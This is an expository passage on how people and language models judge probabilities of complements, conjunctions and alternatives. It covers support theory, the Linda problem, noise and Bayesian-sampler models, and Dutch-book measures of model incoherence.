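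### Why compatible evidence enlarges the gap

Evidence can make every suspect in a detective story look more suspicious, but their probabilities of being the only culprit must still add up to 1. Koehler and colleagues gave people two crime stories with four suspects each, then added details that strengthened the suspects' motives. The sum of the four judged probabilities rose from 1.67 to 1.94 in an embezzlement case and from 1.43 to 1.81 in a murder case. They call this increase the enhancement effect.

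In a larger set of judgments, 115 people estimated the probability that a social science student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, given one course the student had taken. The instructions reminded them that giving a major 35% leaves 65% for the others. Even so, the four probabilities added up to 2.18 for a statistics course, 1.96 for Western Civilization, 1.61 for French Literature and 1.42 for Modern Physics. Another group had rated the first two courses much more closely related to all four majors than the last two.

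The support formula doesn't predict this if packing always removes the same fraction of support. Doubling the support for every hypothesis would then double both the numerator and the denominator, leaving each judged probability unchanged. Koehler and colleagues therefore let the loss grow with the support for the hypothesis in question:

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)), where w = 1 − b × s(A)

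Here b is a positive constant. The idea is that a person with a strong suspect spends less effort examining the others one by one. Suppose b is 0.1 and four suspects each have support 2. Then w is 0.8, each suspect gets a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.8 × 6) ≈ 0.29, and the four probabilities add up to 1.18. If new evidence raises every support to 4, w falls to 0.6, each suspect gets 4 / (4 + 0.6 × 12) ≈ 0.36, and the total rises to 1.43.

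For the college majors, this model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the judgments, compared with 0.62 for a constant w. The crime stories provided weaker evidence, because the estimate of b was not statistically distinguishable from 0. Question format also affected the totals. In a second experiment, estimates for individual students added up to 1.87 for statistics and 1.57 for French Literature. When people instead estimated the share of students in each major, the totals fell to 1.61 and 1.11.

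Conflicting evidence has a similar effect. In Koehler's flu experiment, the total was 128% when the symptoms pointed to two or more strains and 107% when they pointed to one or none. When only the rarest symptom was present, the total was 93%, below the theory's minimum, although this average came from just 16 people.

### Complements that do not add up to one

Support theory's formula predicts that the judged probabilities of two complementary hypotheses add up to 1, whatever the support values. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report judgments that violate this prediction. They asked some people how probable it is that alcohol has a lower freezing point than gasoline, and asked others the reverse. The average answers added up to less than 1, a pattern called superadditivity. Macchi and colleagues attribute it to differences in how people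 gather supporting evidence and to people paying less attention to the hypothesis the question doesn't ask about. Someone who knows little about alcohol's freezing point may give a low probability without considering that the case for gasoline is just as weak.

Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the probabilities people give to a hypothesis and its complement sometimes add up to more than 1 and sometimes to less. To fit these results, support theory's formula has to treat the hypothesis being judged differently from its alternative.

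How people learned the evidence can also affect whether their probabilities for two alternatives add up to 1. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (Windschitl, 2000) describes an experiment by Craig McKenzie in which some people learned to tell two fictional diseases apart, while others learned to recognize each disease separately. All of them then judged patients who had exactly one of the two. The first group's probabilities mostly added up to 1. The second group's tended to exceed 1 when the symptoms fit both diseases and fall below 1 when they fit neither.

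Windschitl argues that people divide 100% between the alternatives because they are asked for a number. In his experiment, 440 students read scenarios in which the evidence was either strong for every possibility or weak for every possibility. They answered on either a percentage scale or a scale of phrases such as "extremely likely", both scored from 0 to 10. For two candidates for a political award, the combined score on the percentage scale was 9.9 with weak evidence and 10.5 with strong evidence. On the verbal scale, it rose from 10.3 to 12.4. This increase shows that greater certainty about one candidate didn't fully reduce certainty about the other, although a verbal score of 12.4 doesn't mean 124%. Support theory's formula may therefore describe the percentages people report but not the certainty behind them.

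### When listing cases lowers the estimate

Unpacking can also reduce a judged probability. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples had no effect and listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease".

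Hadjichristidis and colleagues had found the same pattern with 162 British and American students. In one question, students read about Sarah, an eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Other versions used "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across the questions, the average likelihood rating was 56.2 without examples, 57.3 with representative ones and 44.6 with unrepresentative ones. Students who had only memorized the unrepresentative examples beforehand averaged 55.0, so the drop came from including them in the question.

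According to Sloman and colleagues, people judge a broad category by its typical members. If the question gives examples, people may consider those instead, so the effect on the estimate depends on how much support the examples have. The researchers found that atypical examples with strong support could raise the estimate. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 participants. Estimates were higher for descriptions with diverse examples, such as "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city", than for ones with similar examples, such as "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city".

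These results contradict the assumption that s(A) is never greater than s(A₁ or A₂), but not the formula that turns support into probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest, as one repair, averaging the support of the examples instead of adding it. If a typical example has support 6 and an untypical one has support 2, a person who thinks only of the typical example gives the category 6, while one who averages both gives it 4. The high totals for separately judged alternatives require only that a packed alternative has less support than the sum of its parts, so they don't depend on how s(A) compares with s(A₁ or A₂).

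### Alternative answers and successive steps

Support theory applies to the possible answers to a problem. Suppose someone considers three possible answers to the pen problem: 5, 6, or some other number. The theory predicts that the judged probabilities of "5" and "not 5" add up to 1, and that the probabilities of the three possibilities, judged separately, add up to at least 1. It also predicts that replacing "not 5" with "6 or some other number" will lower the judged probability of 5 or leave it unchanged. The experiments on untypical examples make this last prediction doubtful if 6 is an implausible answer.

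A correct solution needs every step to be right, unlike a death, which has one of several alternative causes. The probability that all the steps are right is therefore no higher than that of any single step, whereas a whole made of alternatives is at least as probable as any one of them. Support theory has no rule for deriving s(A and B) from s(A) and s(B), so it doesn't predict how a person who gives 0.95 to each of five steps will rate the whole chain. Errors in judging such combinations, including the conjunction fallacy of rating "A and B" above A, need a separate explanation.

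Support theory does apply to the location of the first mistake, because only one step can be the first mistake even if several steps are wrong. In the three-step pen problem, the probabilities that the first mistake is in step 1, 2 or 3 should add up to the probability that the solution contains any mistake. The theory predicts that if people judge the three locations separately, the total will tend to exceed their estimate for "there is a mistake somewhere". They would then be more confident in the whole solution than their judgments of the separate steps justify.

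## How people judge conjunctions and chains of events

Suppose 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, and someone draws a marble seven times, putting it back after each draw. The probability that all seven are red is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on this event or on a single red draw from a bag that was half red. The single draw is the better bet, at 0.50, but most people chose the seven draws.

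People also chose between the same single draw and drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. The probability of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52, but most people preferred the single draw. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, concluded that people judge the probability of a compound event to be too close to the probabilities of its components. They therefore overestimate the chance of a run of successes and underestimate the chance of at least one success.

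These bets are the closest human parallel to a chain of reasoning steps. They are simpler because the draws are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the exact probability of the compound event. The bets also show only whether people judged each compound event to be more or less likely than 0.50, not how far off their estimates were.

### Anchoring on a single step

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explain Bar-Hillel's results by anchoring, in which people start from an available number, here the probability of one success, and adjust it too little. People therefore overestimate the chance of seven successes in a row when each has probability 0.9, and underestimate the chance of at least one success in seven tries when each has probability 0.1.

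An unfinished calculation can also serve as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the list began with 8 and 512 when it began with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little. Someone who estimates a long product such as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × ... in the same way will guess too high, because each further factor lowers the product.

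Even an irrelevant number can be an anchor. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 Americans and asked some whether the United Nations has more or fewer than 12 African members, and others whether it has more or fewer than 65. The first group then estimated 26 members on average, and the second group estimated 48.

If people always adjust by the same fraction of the distance from the single-step probability to the correct value, their error grows with the length of the chain. Someone who adjusts halfway from 0.9 estimates the probability of seven successes as 0.69, which is 0.21 too high. For twenty successes, the estimate is 0.51 and the correct value is 0.12, so the error is 0.39. Tversky and Kahneman say people also overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when many things must go right. They expect people to underestimate the chance that a complex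 system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail when the failure of any one of its many components could cause it.

### The Linda problem

An anchored estimate for seven successes is too high, but still below 0.9. People sometimes make the worse mistake of judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. This violates the conjunction rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A, since A is true whenever "A and B" is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated the mistake with a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement.

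Of these students, 85% chose the second statement. Tversky and Kahneman call it a conjunction fallacy when the same person judges both statements and rates the conjunction as more probable. They call it a conjunction error when different groups judge the statements and the conjunction gets the higher average.

Tversky and Kahneman expected people who saw both statements to notice the conjunction rule, under which Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But when undergraduates ranked statements about Linda from most to least probable, they gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, whether or not the same list contained both. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, violated the rule in 85% of cases.

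The between-group version of the test still produces the conjunction fallacy. Toubia and colleagues showed each participant only one of the statements and asked them to rate it from 1 ("extremely improbable") to 6 ("extremely probable"). The average rating was 2.43 for the bank teller statement and 3.38 for the feminist bank teller statement. When the same people answered again a few weeks later, the averages were 2.52 and 3.35.

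Tversky and Kahneman explain these judgments by representativeness, meaning that people judge how well a statement fits the description and report the result as a probability. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, so the added detail improves the fit even though it reduces the number of people the statement could describe. When another group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, the average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for probability.

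People also make this mistake with sequences of events. In one experiment, people chose a sequence to bet on in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with a green added at the start, so it can never win when the first loses. Starting at any given roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of about 0.008 and the longer one about 0.005. But the extra green makes the longer sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

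### Do people misread the question?

One objection is that people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case choosing the other statement can be sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent this reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the statement, which reduced the rate of the fallacy to 57%. Asking people which statement they would bet on, without mentioning probability, gave a rate of 56%.

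They also tested with physicians whether people take a single item to exclude the other. The physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% ranked a combination of a typical and an unusual symptom above the unusual symptom alone. Afterward, 60 of 62 physicians confirmed that they had taken a listed symptom to be one of possibly several, not the only one. This reading also makes the between-group results hard to explain, because people who saw "bank teller" alone saw no contrasting statement that would suggest "and not a feminist".

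A related objection is that people reason well about frequencies but not about the probability of a single case. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, review experiments that ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each statement, where the fallacy rate falls to between 20% and 40%. In experiments with bets, or with "A and not B" as a separate option, the rate is between 10% and 50%. The wording of the Linda problem therefore accounts for much of the original 85% rate, but not all of it.

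Representativeness can't be the whole explanation either. Costello and Watts point to studies in which people commit the conjunction fallacy about imaginary aliens, for whom they have no stereotype. They also point to studies in which people commit it about two unrelated people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist, a combination that no single person can resemble.

### Probability theory plus noise

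Costello and Watts propose that people follow probability theory but make random errors. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting how many remembered episodes contain it. Each episode has a flag that is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the person misreads any flag with probability d. If the error-free answer is P, the average estimate is:

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d − 2dP

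The first term covers the flags of 1 that the person reads correctly, and the second covers the flags of 0 that the person misreads. If P is 0.9 and d is 0.25, the average estimate is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. An event with P = 0.1 gets 0.30, and one with P = 0.5 stays at 0.50. The errors don't cancel because a common event has more 1s to misread than 0s, and a rare event has more 0s. Every average therefore moves a fraction 2d of the way toward one half.

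The model also explains subadditivity, which support theory attributes to the way people describe events. Each of n exclusive parts adds its own d, so their total exceeds the judgment of the whole by (n − 1)d on average. For two complementary events, the upward and downward shifts are equal, so the total stays at 1.

In this model, conjunction fallacies arise because estimates vary around their averages. A single estimate for "A and B" can be higher than one for A, even though the average for "A and B" is never higher than the average for A. This happens most often when A rarely occurs without B, because the two averages are then close together. The Linda problem is such a case, since a bank teller like her would probably be a feminist. If A never occurred without B, the two estimates would have the same distribution, and the estimate for the conjunction would be higher half the time. The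 model therefore can't produce fallacy rates above 50%.

### Sums that cancel the noise

For any two events, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Under the noise model, each estimate is on average (1 − 2d) times the error-free probability, plus d. When these estimates replace the probabilities in the identity, the error-free probabilities cancel, and so do the d's, because two terms are added and two are subtracted. The sum should therefore average zero even if every estimate in it is biased.

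Other identities have more plus signs than minus signs, so some of the d's don't cancel. Suppose P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.4 and P(A and B) = 0.3, which makes P(A or B) 0.7. With d = 0.25, the average estimates are 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.60, and the addition identity gives 0.55 + 0.45 − 0.40 − 0.60 = 0. But "A and not B" also has a probability of 0.3, so its average estimate is 0.40. Probability theory requires P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) to be zero, but the average estimates give 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.55 = 0.25.

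Costello and Watts tested this by asking students about the weather on a random day in Ireland, including combinations such as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". The students answered on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events, and in the second, 66 people judged 9 pairs.

| Combination that should equal zero | Prediction with noise | Observed average |
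|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.66 and −3.90 |
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.50 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.74 |

The addition identity came close to zero in both experiments, although people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% and 46% of cases. Three other combinations, in which one d should remain after the others cancel, averaged between 22.5 and 26.2. Costello and Watts argue that rules of thumb can't explain the near-zero result, because nothing in them would make the errors in four separate judgments cancel.

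This evidence is weaker than it looks. The average of −3.90 in the second experiment would be more than three standard errors from zero if the 594 values were independent, although values from the same person aren't. The 2d result isn't separate confirmation, because the combination in the last row is the sum of the one in the second row, the same combination with A and B swapped, and the addition identity. If the addition identity is near zero and the other two are each near 25, the sum has to be near 50, whatever causes the bias.

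A rule of thumb can also make the terms of the addition identity cancel. Costello and Watts discuss a model by Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and colleagues in which people average the probabilities of the two events, giving more weight to the lower one for "and" and to the higher one for "or". Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The conjunction gets 0.38 and the disjunction 0.62, which add up to 1, the same as 0.8 + 0.2. The terms cancel for every pair of events when "and" and "or" use the same two weights with the order swapped.

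The two models predict different remainders when A is split into its parts. Under the noise model, d should be the same for every pair of events. Under the averaging model, with the weights above, the remainder is 0.50 for two events that each have a probability of 0.5, but 0.34 for events with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Testing this requires results for each pair, because averaging over all pairs hides the difference.

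The models also make different predictions about how noise affects the conjunction fallacy. If people average the probabilities of A and B, they rate "A and B" above the less likely of the two whenever the two differ, so noise can only make the fallacy rarer. In Costello and Watts's model, noise causes the fallacy. Costello and Watts used the identities to estimate each person's noise level, d, and found that people with a higher d committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because a high estimate for "A and B" raises both the measured d and the number of fallacies.

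Nilsson and colleagues found more conjunction fallacies after averaging each person's answers from two rounds, although averaging should reduce noise. Costello and Watts attribute this to rounding. When people answer in steps of 10%, they often give a conjunction and one of its parts the same probability, which doesn't count as a fallacy. Averaging two answers breaks many of these ties. In their simulation, averaging raised the fallacy rate from 16% to 19%.

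### The Bayesian sampler

Misreading a quarter of one's memories seems like a lot. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same averages without any misreading. They suggest that people imagine or recall a small number of cases and correct for how few there are. Someone who thinks of N cases and finds the event in S of them could answer S/N, but two hits out of two would then mean certainty. A Bayesian instead combines the sample with a prior, which is an assumption about which probabilities are likely before seeing any cases. With a symmetric prior of strength β, the estimate is:

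(S + β) / (N + 2β)

This is equivalent to adding β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses. With β = 1 and two cases, the possible answers are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Since S is N × P on average, the average estimate is:

(N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with d = β / (N + 2β). With two cases (N = 2) and β = 1, d is 0.25, so an event with probability 0.9 again gets 0.70 on average. The pull toward one half cancels out of the addition identity for the same reason as before. In this account, the pull is a reasonable correction that makes estimates from small samples more accurate but less coherent. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models.

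The two accounts predict the same average judgments for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, but they differ on how much answers vary. When people read all the flags in memory, the variance is d(1 − d) divided by the number of flags, whatever the event. For the Bayesian sampler, the variance is N × P(1 − P) / (N + 2β)², which is highest at P = 0.5 and falls to zero for certain and impossible events. The accounts also make different predictions for conditional probabilities. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that their Bayesian sampler fit the average judgments better. Which account better fit the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases they assumed people sample.

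Both accounts can explain fallacy rates above 50% if conjunctions are harder to judge than single events. Costello and Watts (2017) allow more noise for conjunctions, and Zhu and colleagues allow fewer samples. Suppose P(A) is 0.05 and P(A and B) is 0.04. With β = 1, six samples for A and two for the conjunction, the average estimate is 0.16 for A and 0.27 for the conjunction, so the conjunction is judged more likely even on average, as in the between-group Linda problem.

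This change can shift the average of the addition identity slightly away from zero. If d is higher by Δ for conjunctions and disjunctions, the average is 2Δ × (P(A) + P(B) − 1). With Δ = 0.05 and two events whose probabilities add up to 0.6, that is −4 points on a scale of 100, about as large as the deviation in the second weather experiment.

### Noise or the strength of the evidence?

Support theory and representativeness both explain judgments by how strongly the evidence seems to favor a description. In the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, the evidence affects judgments only through the underlying probabilities. For four mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, both models predict that the judged probabilities add up to 1 + 2d. The total can exceed 2 only if d exceeds 0.5, which would mean that people misread most of their memories.

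The judgments about college majors in Koehler and colleagues' experiment exceed this limit. The total of 1.42 for a student who had taken Modern Physics requires a d of 0.21, but the total of 2.18 for a student who had taken statistics would require an impossible d of 0.59. The number of possibilities was the same in both cases, so the increase must come from the evidence.

The effects of wording also favor explanations based on evidence. Listing atypical diseases lowered the judged probability of death from disease, while listing typical ones didn't. Extra noise in judgments of complicated descriptions can't explain this difference, because both lists describe the same event and are about equally complicated.

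Complementary events can't distinguish between the two kinds of theory, because both predict probabilities that add up to 1. The totals below 1 for the freezing points of alcohol and gasoline therefore count against both. The addition identity can't test support theory either, because support theory has no rule for conjunctions.

The noise accounts don't easily explain Bar-Hillel's bets. Symmetric noise can move the average estimate for the seven draws from 0.48 toward 0.50 but never past it, even if the compound event is noisier, and the average estimate for the single draw stays at 0.50. A clear majority for the seven draws must therefore have another cause, such as anchoring. If people multiplied noisy probabilities for each of the seven draws, their estimate would be even lower, because a d of 0.05 turns 0.9 into 0.86, and 0.86⁷ is only 0.35. Costello and Watts could reply that their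 model is about remembered events, not bags of marbles with known proportions.

Some of the Linda results are also hard to explain by noise. On a scale from 1 to 9, one group of 119 students gave the bank teller an average of 3.5 and the feminist bank teller 5.6. If the midpoint of 5 stands for a probability of one half, no amount of noise can produce this pair. When the conjunction's probability is above one half, the bank teller's must be too, and noise would never lower it to 3.5. It is doubtful that the midpoint of a verbal scale stands for one half, though, and in the survey by Toubia and colleagues both averages were below the midpoint.

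### What noise does to step probabilities

Noise can make a whole chain seem overrated even when it isn't. In the earlier example, five steps with conditional probabilities of 0.95 are all correct with probability 0.774. A Bayesian sampler with eight samples and β = 1 has d = 0.1, so its average judgment is 0.86 for each step and 0.72 for the whole chain. The product of the five step judgments is only 0.47, which makes 0.72 look much too high, although it is slightly below the correct value of 0.774.

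Someone who anchors on a single step may instead give each step the correct 0.95 and the whole chain 0.85. The chain again gets more than the product of its steps, but this time its probability is too high. Comparing the judgments with each other can't distinguish the two cases, so a researcher also has to count how often the steps and whole chains are right.

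## How language models judge complements and alternatives

Researchers can test a language model's coherence without knowing the correct answers. They ask the model several logically linked questions, such as how likely it is to rain tomorrow and how likely it is not to rain, and check whether a single probability distribution fits all the answers.

Researchers usually ask each question in a separate conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, distinguish this from asking all the questions in one conversation. Separate conversations test whether all the model's answers fit one distribution. A shared conversation tests only whether the model stays consistent within it, which is easier because its earlier answers are in the context. For example, a model that has just given rain a probability of 70% can subtract to get 30% for no rain.

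### Negations, narrower claims and broader claims

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) collected 517 uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They paired each claim with its negation, a narrower version and a broader version. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. The narrower version can't be more probable than the original, and the broader version can't be less probable.

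All seven models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, broke these rules often. GPT-4o missed the negation rule by more than 10 percentage points on 59% of claims, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did so on 94%. The average was 72%, and it was 73% with a prompt to think step by step.

The results for narrower and broader claims understate how well models do, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. Equal probabilities don't break either rule, and models that answer in round numbers produce many ties. GPT-4o rated the narrower claim below the original in 66% of cases and the broader claim above it in 74%. When the researchers instead averaged the five most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities, these rates rose to 76% and 83%, perhaps because such averages seldom tie. GPT-4o's failure rate on negations barely changed, at 58%.

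### Ten questions about each item

The most detailed test of complements and alternatives, in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), uses 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, it reads passages from a medical study and judges whether they support an affirmative, negative or inconclusive answer to the study's question.

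Each item has ten questions: three on whether a given label applies, three on whether it does not apply, three on whether one of the other two labels applies, and one on which label applies. If the answers come from one distribution, the probabilities of "entailment" and "not entailment" add up to 1, as do those of the three single labels, and "not entailment" has the same probability as "neutral or contradiction".

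Li and colleagues asked two models these questions. Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe, returns probabilities instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary open-weight language model, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. They measured Qwen's answers with two readouts. The first-token readout compares the probabilities that the reply begins with "yes" or "no". The other readout is a probability that the model writes out. The table shows the results for the 480 pairs, each consisting of a label and its negation, counting any probability above 0.5 as a "yes".

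| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev is the most coherent of the three models on average, but random variation alone doesn't explain its error. Identical requests to Jev return slightly different numbers, and that much variation would give a coherent model an error of only about 0.013.

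Answers close to 0 or 1 make a coherence test easy to pass, so Li and colleagues also compared Jev with Qwen's first-token readout on pairs where the two gave a label similar probabilities. Jev's error on these pairs was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. Qwen's error rose to 0.385 without the labels that produce double negatives such as "not contradiction", so misreading double negatives probably doesn't explain its larger error.

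Jev's errors occur mostly at intermediate probabilities. Its pairs were off by 0.142 when it gave the label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but by only 0.018 when it gave the label at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token errors were about as large at the extremes (0.272) as in the middle (0.296). Qwen's first-token readout gave "entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "not entailment" 0.42, so the estimated probability of entailment is 0.11 when asked for directly, but 0.58 when calculated by subtracting the probability of "not entailment" from 1. The same could happen with a step probability, because a researcher can get it by asking either whether the step is right or whether it is wrong.

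### Alternatives that add up to more or less than one

Support theory predicts that people's probabilities for three exclusive alternatives, judged separately, add up to more than 1. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items, with an average total of 1.14. Qwen's first-token probabilities added up to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 on 132 items. Only Jev therefore shows the subadditivity found in people.

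Li and colleagues traced these totals to particular kinds of question. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so coherent probabilities for the single labels must average 1/3, whichever labels are right. The probabilities for statements that cover the other two labels must average 2/3.

| Kind of statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
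| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | Not tested |

The probabilities Jev assigns to single labels are about 0.047 too high on average. This excess is counted once when the probabilities of a label and its negation are added, and three times when those of the three labels are added, so the three-label sum is further from 1. A general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the excess, because Jev's average probability for negated statements is nearly right and its average for "Y or Z" is too low.

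Qwen's stated probabilities for single labels add up to about 0.91 for the sentence pairs and 1.22 for the medical questions. These opposite errors cancel in the overall average, which is about 1.03, close to the correct total of 1.

Support theory also predicts that unpacking "not X" into "Y or Z" raises its probability. In both models, the probability fell, from 0.674 to 0.624 for Jev and from 0.498 to 0.435 for Qwen's first-token readout. This may not be a fair test of the theory, though. Unpacking works in people partly by bringing overlooked possibilities to mind, and it couldn't do that here because every question began by defining all three labels.

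When asked which label applies, Jev gives the options probabilities that always add up to 1. But for the same label, these differed by 0.09 on average from the probabilities it gave in answer to yes-or-no questions. Rescaling the yes-or-no probabilities to add up to 1 didn't reduce the difference.

### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Measuring a separate error for each rule becomes unwieldy when many events are linked. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines all the rules into one number by treating a model's probabilities as prices. A contract on an event costs the probability the model gives that event and pays 1 if the event happens. In a simple example from Filbry and colleagues, exactly one of two events will happen, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If the model buys a contract on each, it pays 1.10 and gets back 1.

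Such a Dutch book exists whenever a set of probabilities is incoherent, and never when it is coherent, as the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved. Andrews and Sarkar use the size of the best one as their measure. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i and bᵢ is the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against it), the measure is:

incoherence = the largest possible value, over all bets with |b₁| + |b₂| + ... ≤ 1, of the worst-case sum of bᵢ × (outcomeᵢ − pᵢ)

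The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The total stake must be limited because anyone who can make a sure profit could otherwise double it by doubling every bet. Dragonevskiy, who wants to train models against a betting opponent, traces guaranteed-loss measures of incoherence to statistical work from 2002.

In one case from the study, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

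A bettor can exploit the gap by buying a third of a contract on each narrow range and selling a third of a contract on the wide one. The purchases cost (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.2611, and the sale brings in 0.8167 / 3 ≈ 0.2722. If the return is between −1 and 1, one of the purchased contracts pays a third, exactly what the bettor owes on the contract sold. Otherwise, no contract pays. The bettor keeps about 0.0111 in either case.

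This profit, 0.0111, also equals the smallest correction that makes the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. Raising the probabilities of the narrow ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering that of the wide range to 0.8056 closes the gap, apart from rounding. For an event and its negation, the profit is half the distance between the sum of their probabilities and 1. Jev's average error of 0.064 on negations would therefore give an average profit of 0.032.

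The error in this example is the reverse of subadditivity, because the model gave the whole a higher probability than its parts combined. Andrews and Sarkar chose this one case because it was particularly incoherent, so it doesn't show a general tendency.

### Large differences in coherence, small ones in accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 pairs of a stock and a date. Each prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns. The researchers divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, about each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges.

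The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, nearly a hundredfold difference. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

Part of the reason may be that there is little to predict. If returns followed a standard normal distribution, a forecaster who ignored the data and always used each event's long-run frequency as its probability would score about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Such a task can reveal inconsistent forecasts even though it leaves little room to show forecasting skill. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

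### Joint events, grouped questions and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. When they added questions about two stocks, such as whether stock A falls sharply while stock B rises sharply, the average profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the model's entire profit in the original test.

Some increase is expected, because the measure can never fall when events are added to the set. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size. In one kind, four joint events made up a single event, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the other, the joint events belonged to different single events and didn't have to match any total. The sets with the extra constraint gave a profit 0.0010 higher for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days.

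Asking about all 14 events in one question reduced the profit almost to zero, about the level that rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered it, but asking about two less closely related events together raised it. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently produce coherent probabilities when the events whose probabilities must fit together appear in the same question. Grouping the questions didn't help Jev, whose negation error was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions separately or in one request.

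Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. Its incoherence therefore comes mostly from consistently giving the same incompatible answers, rather than from the kind of random noise that Costello and Watts propose for people.

Irrelevant remarks can make these answers much worse. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person requesting the forecast, and six of the seven notes they tried increased the profit, in some cases about tenfold. Both "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70% had a measurable effect.

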